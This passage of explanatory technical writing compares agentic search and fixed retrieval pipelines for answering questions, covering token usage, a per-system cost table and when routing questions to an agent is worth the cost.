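In the main comparison, CORE and OpenResearcher retrieved nearly the same amount of text per question with Qwen3.8-27B on BrowseComp-Plus. CORE made 5.1 searches and returned about 3,700 tokens for each, or roughly 18,900 in total. OpenResearcher made 6.0 searches with about 3,000 tokens each, or 18,100 in total. CORE's accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher, so better selection seems to have helped this model beyond what the extra text could explain.

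A check can also prevent searches, which offsets some of the computation it adds. VeriTrace searched more without its page scores and the search strategies based on them. *Test-Time Strategies for More Efficient and Accurate Agentic RAG* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a step to agents like Search-R1, which sometimes retrieve information they have already processed. The step puts retrieved results into context for the model. It required extra model calls, but accuracy rose and the agent retrieved less. In both cases, the version without the step didn't get those extra calls to use for something else, so neither result shows how much of the benefit came from the judgement and how much from the extra calls.

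### Why long searches cost so much

A language model normally rereads everything in its context at each step, so the cost of a search grows faster than the number of steps. If every search adds *a* tokens and the agent makes *n* searches, it reads

$$a+2a+\dots+na=\frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens of search results in total. Twenty searches that return 3,000 tokens each produce 60,000 tokens of text, but the model processes 630,000. Returning shorter results therefore saves text at every later step as well, which is one reason for CORE's snippets and for the previews in SEEDS.

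In Hsu and colleagues' test with GPT-5.4, the median question used about 271,000 tokens. A vanilla system that adds five 512-token passages to a short question processes fewer than 3,000. Most of the 271,000 tokens came from a cache of recently processed text, for which providers charge less.

The total for all 830 questions varies greatly with the system:

| System | Correct (%) | Total cost | Cost per correct answer |
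| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with embeddings, earlier system | 73.0 | $361 | 60 cents |
| GPT-5 with tuned BM25 | 74.6 | $95 | 15 cents |
| GPT-5.5 with tuned BM25 | 83.1 | $292 | 42 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with tuned BM25 | 68.1 | $29 | 5 cents |

Average cost understates the price of the last few points of accuracy. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 with tuned BM25 cost another $197 and gave about 71 more correct answers, or roughly $2.80 for each. That would be cheap for legal research but far too expensive for answering a customer's question about a refund.

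### When each design does better

The software company's assistant mostly gets questions that one search can answer, from a corpus its designers know. A pipeline with a reranker suits these questions. Such a pipeline did at least as well as an agent in most of Ferrazzi and colleagues' tests, cost less, and worked with a smaller model. Even checking whether the refund period has changed doesn't require an agent, because a fixed step can search for this year's policy and last year's separately.

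An agent is worth its cost when the second query depends on the result of the first and the model is capable enough to choose its own steps well. Suppose the company wants to know which supplier caused a delay that led to a refund. The assistant has to find the refund, then the order, then the delivery, using a name or number from each record to search for the next.

Questions about company data can be hard even for current agents. In *Era by Eon* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in 18 of 24 runs with one agent program and 15 with another, a difference that could easily be chance. The tools sometimes mattered much more. On 27 questions whose answers could be computed with code, GPT-6 Astra got 24 right in the agent program that let it run code and 8 in the one that didn't. For such questions, adding a suitable tool may help more than adding searches.

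A company can also use both designs. Suppose an agent costs three times as much per question as a pipeline and one question in ten needs it. Sending only those questions to the agent costs 0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 times as much as using the pipeline alone, but a router has to identify them from their wording. If every question goes to the pipeline first and only its failures go on to the agent, the cost is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 times as much. A sufficiency check then has to detect those failures, or the customer gets the pipeline's wrong answer.
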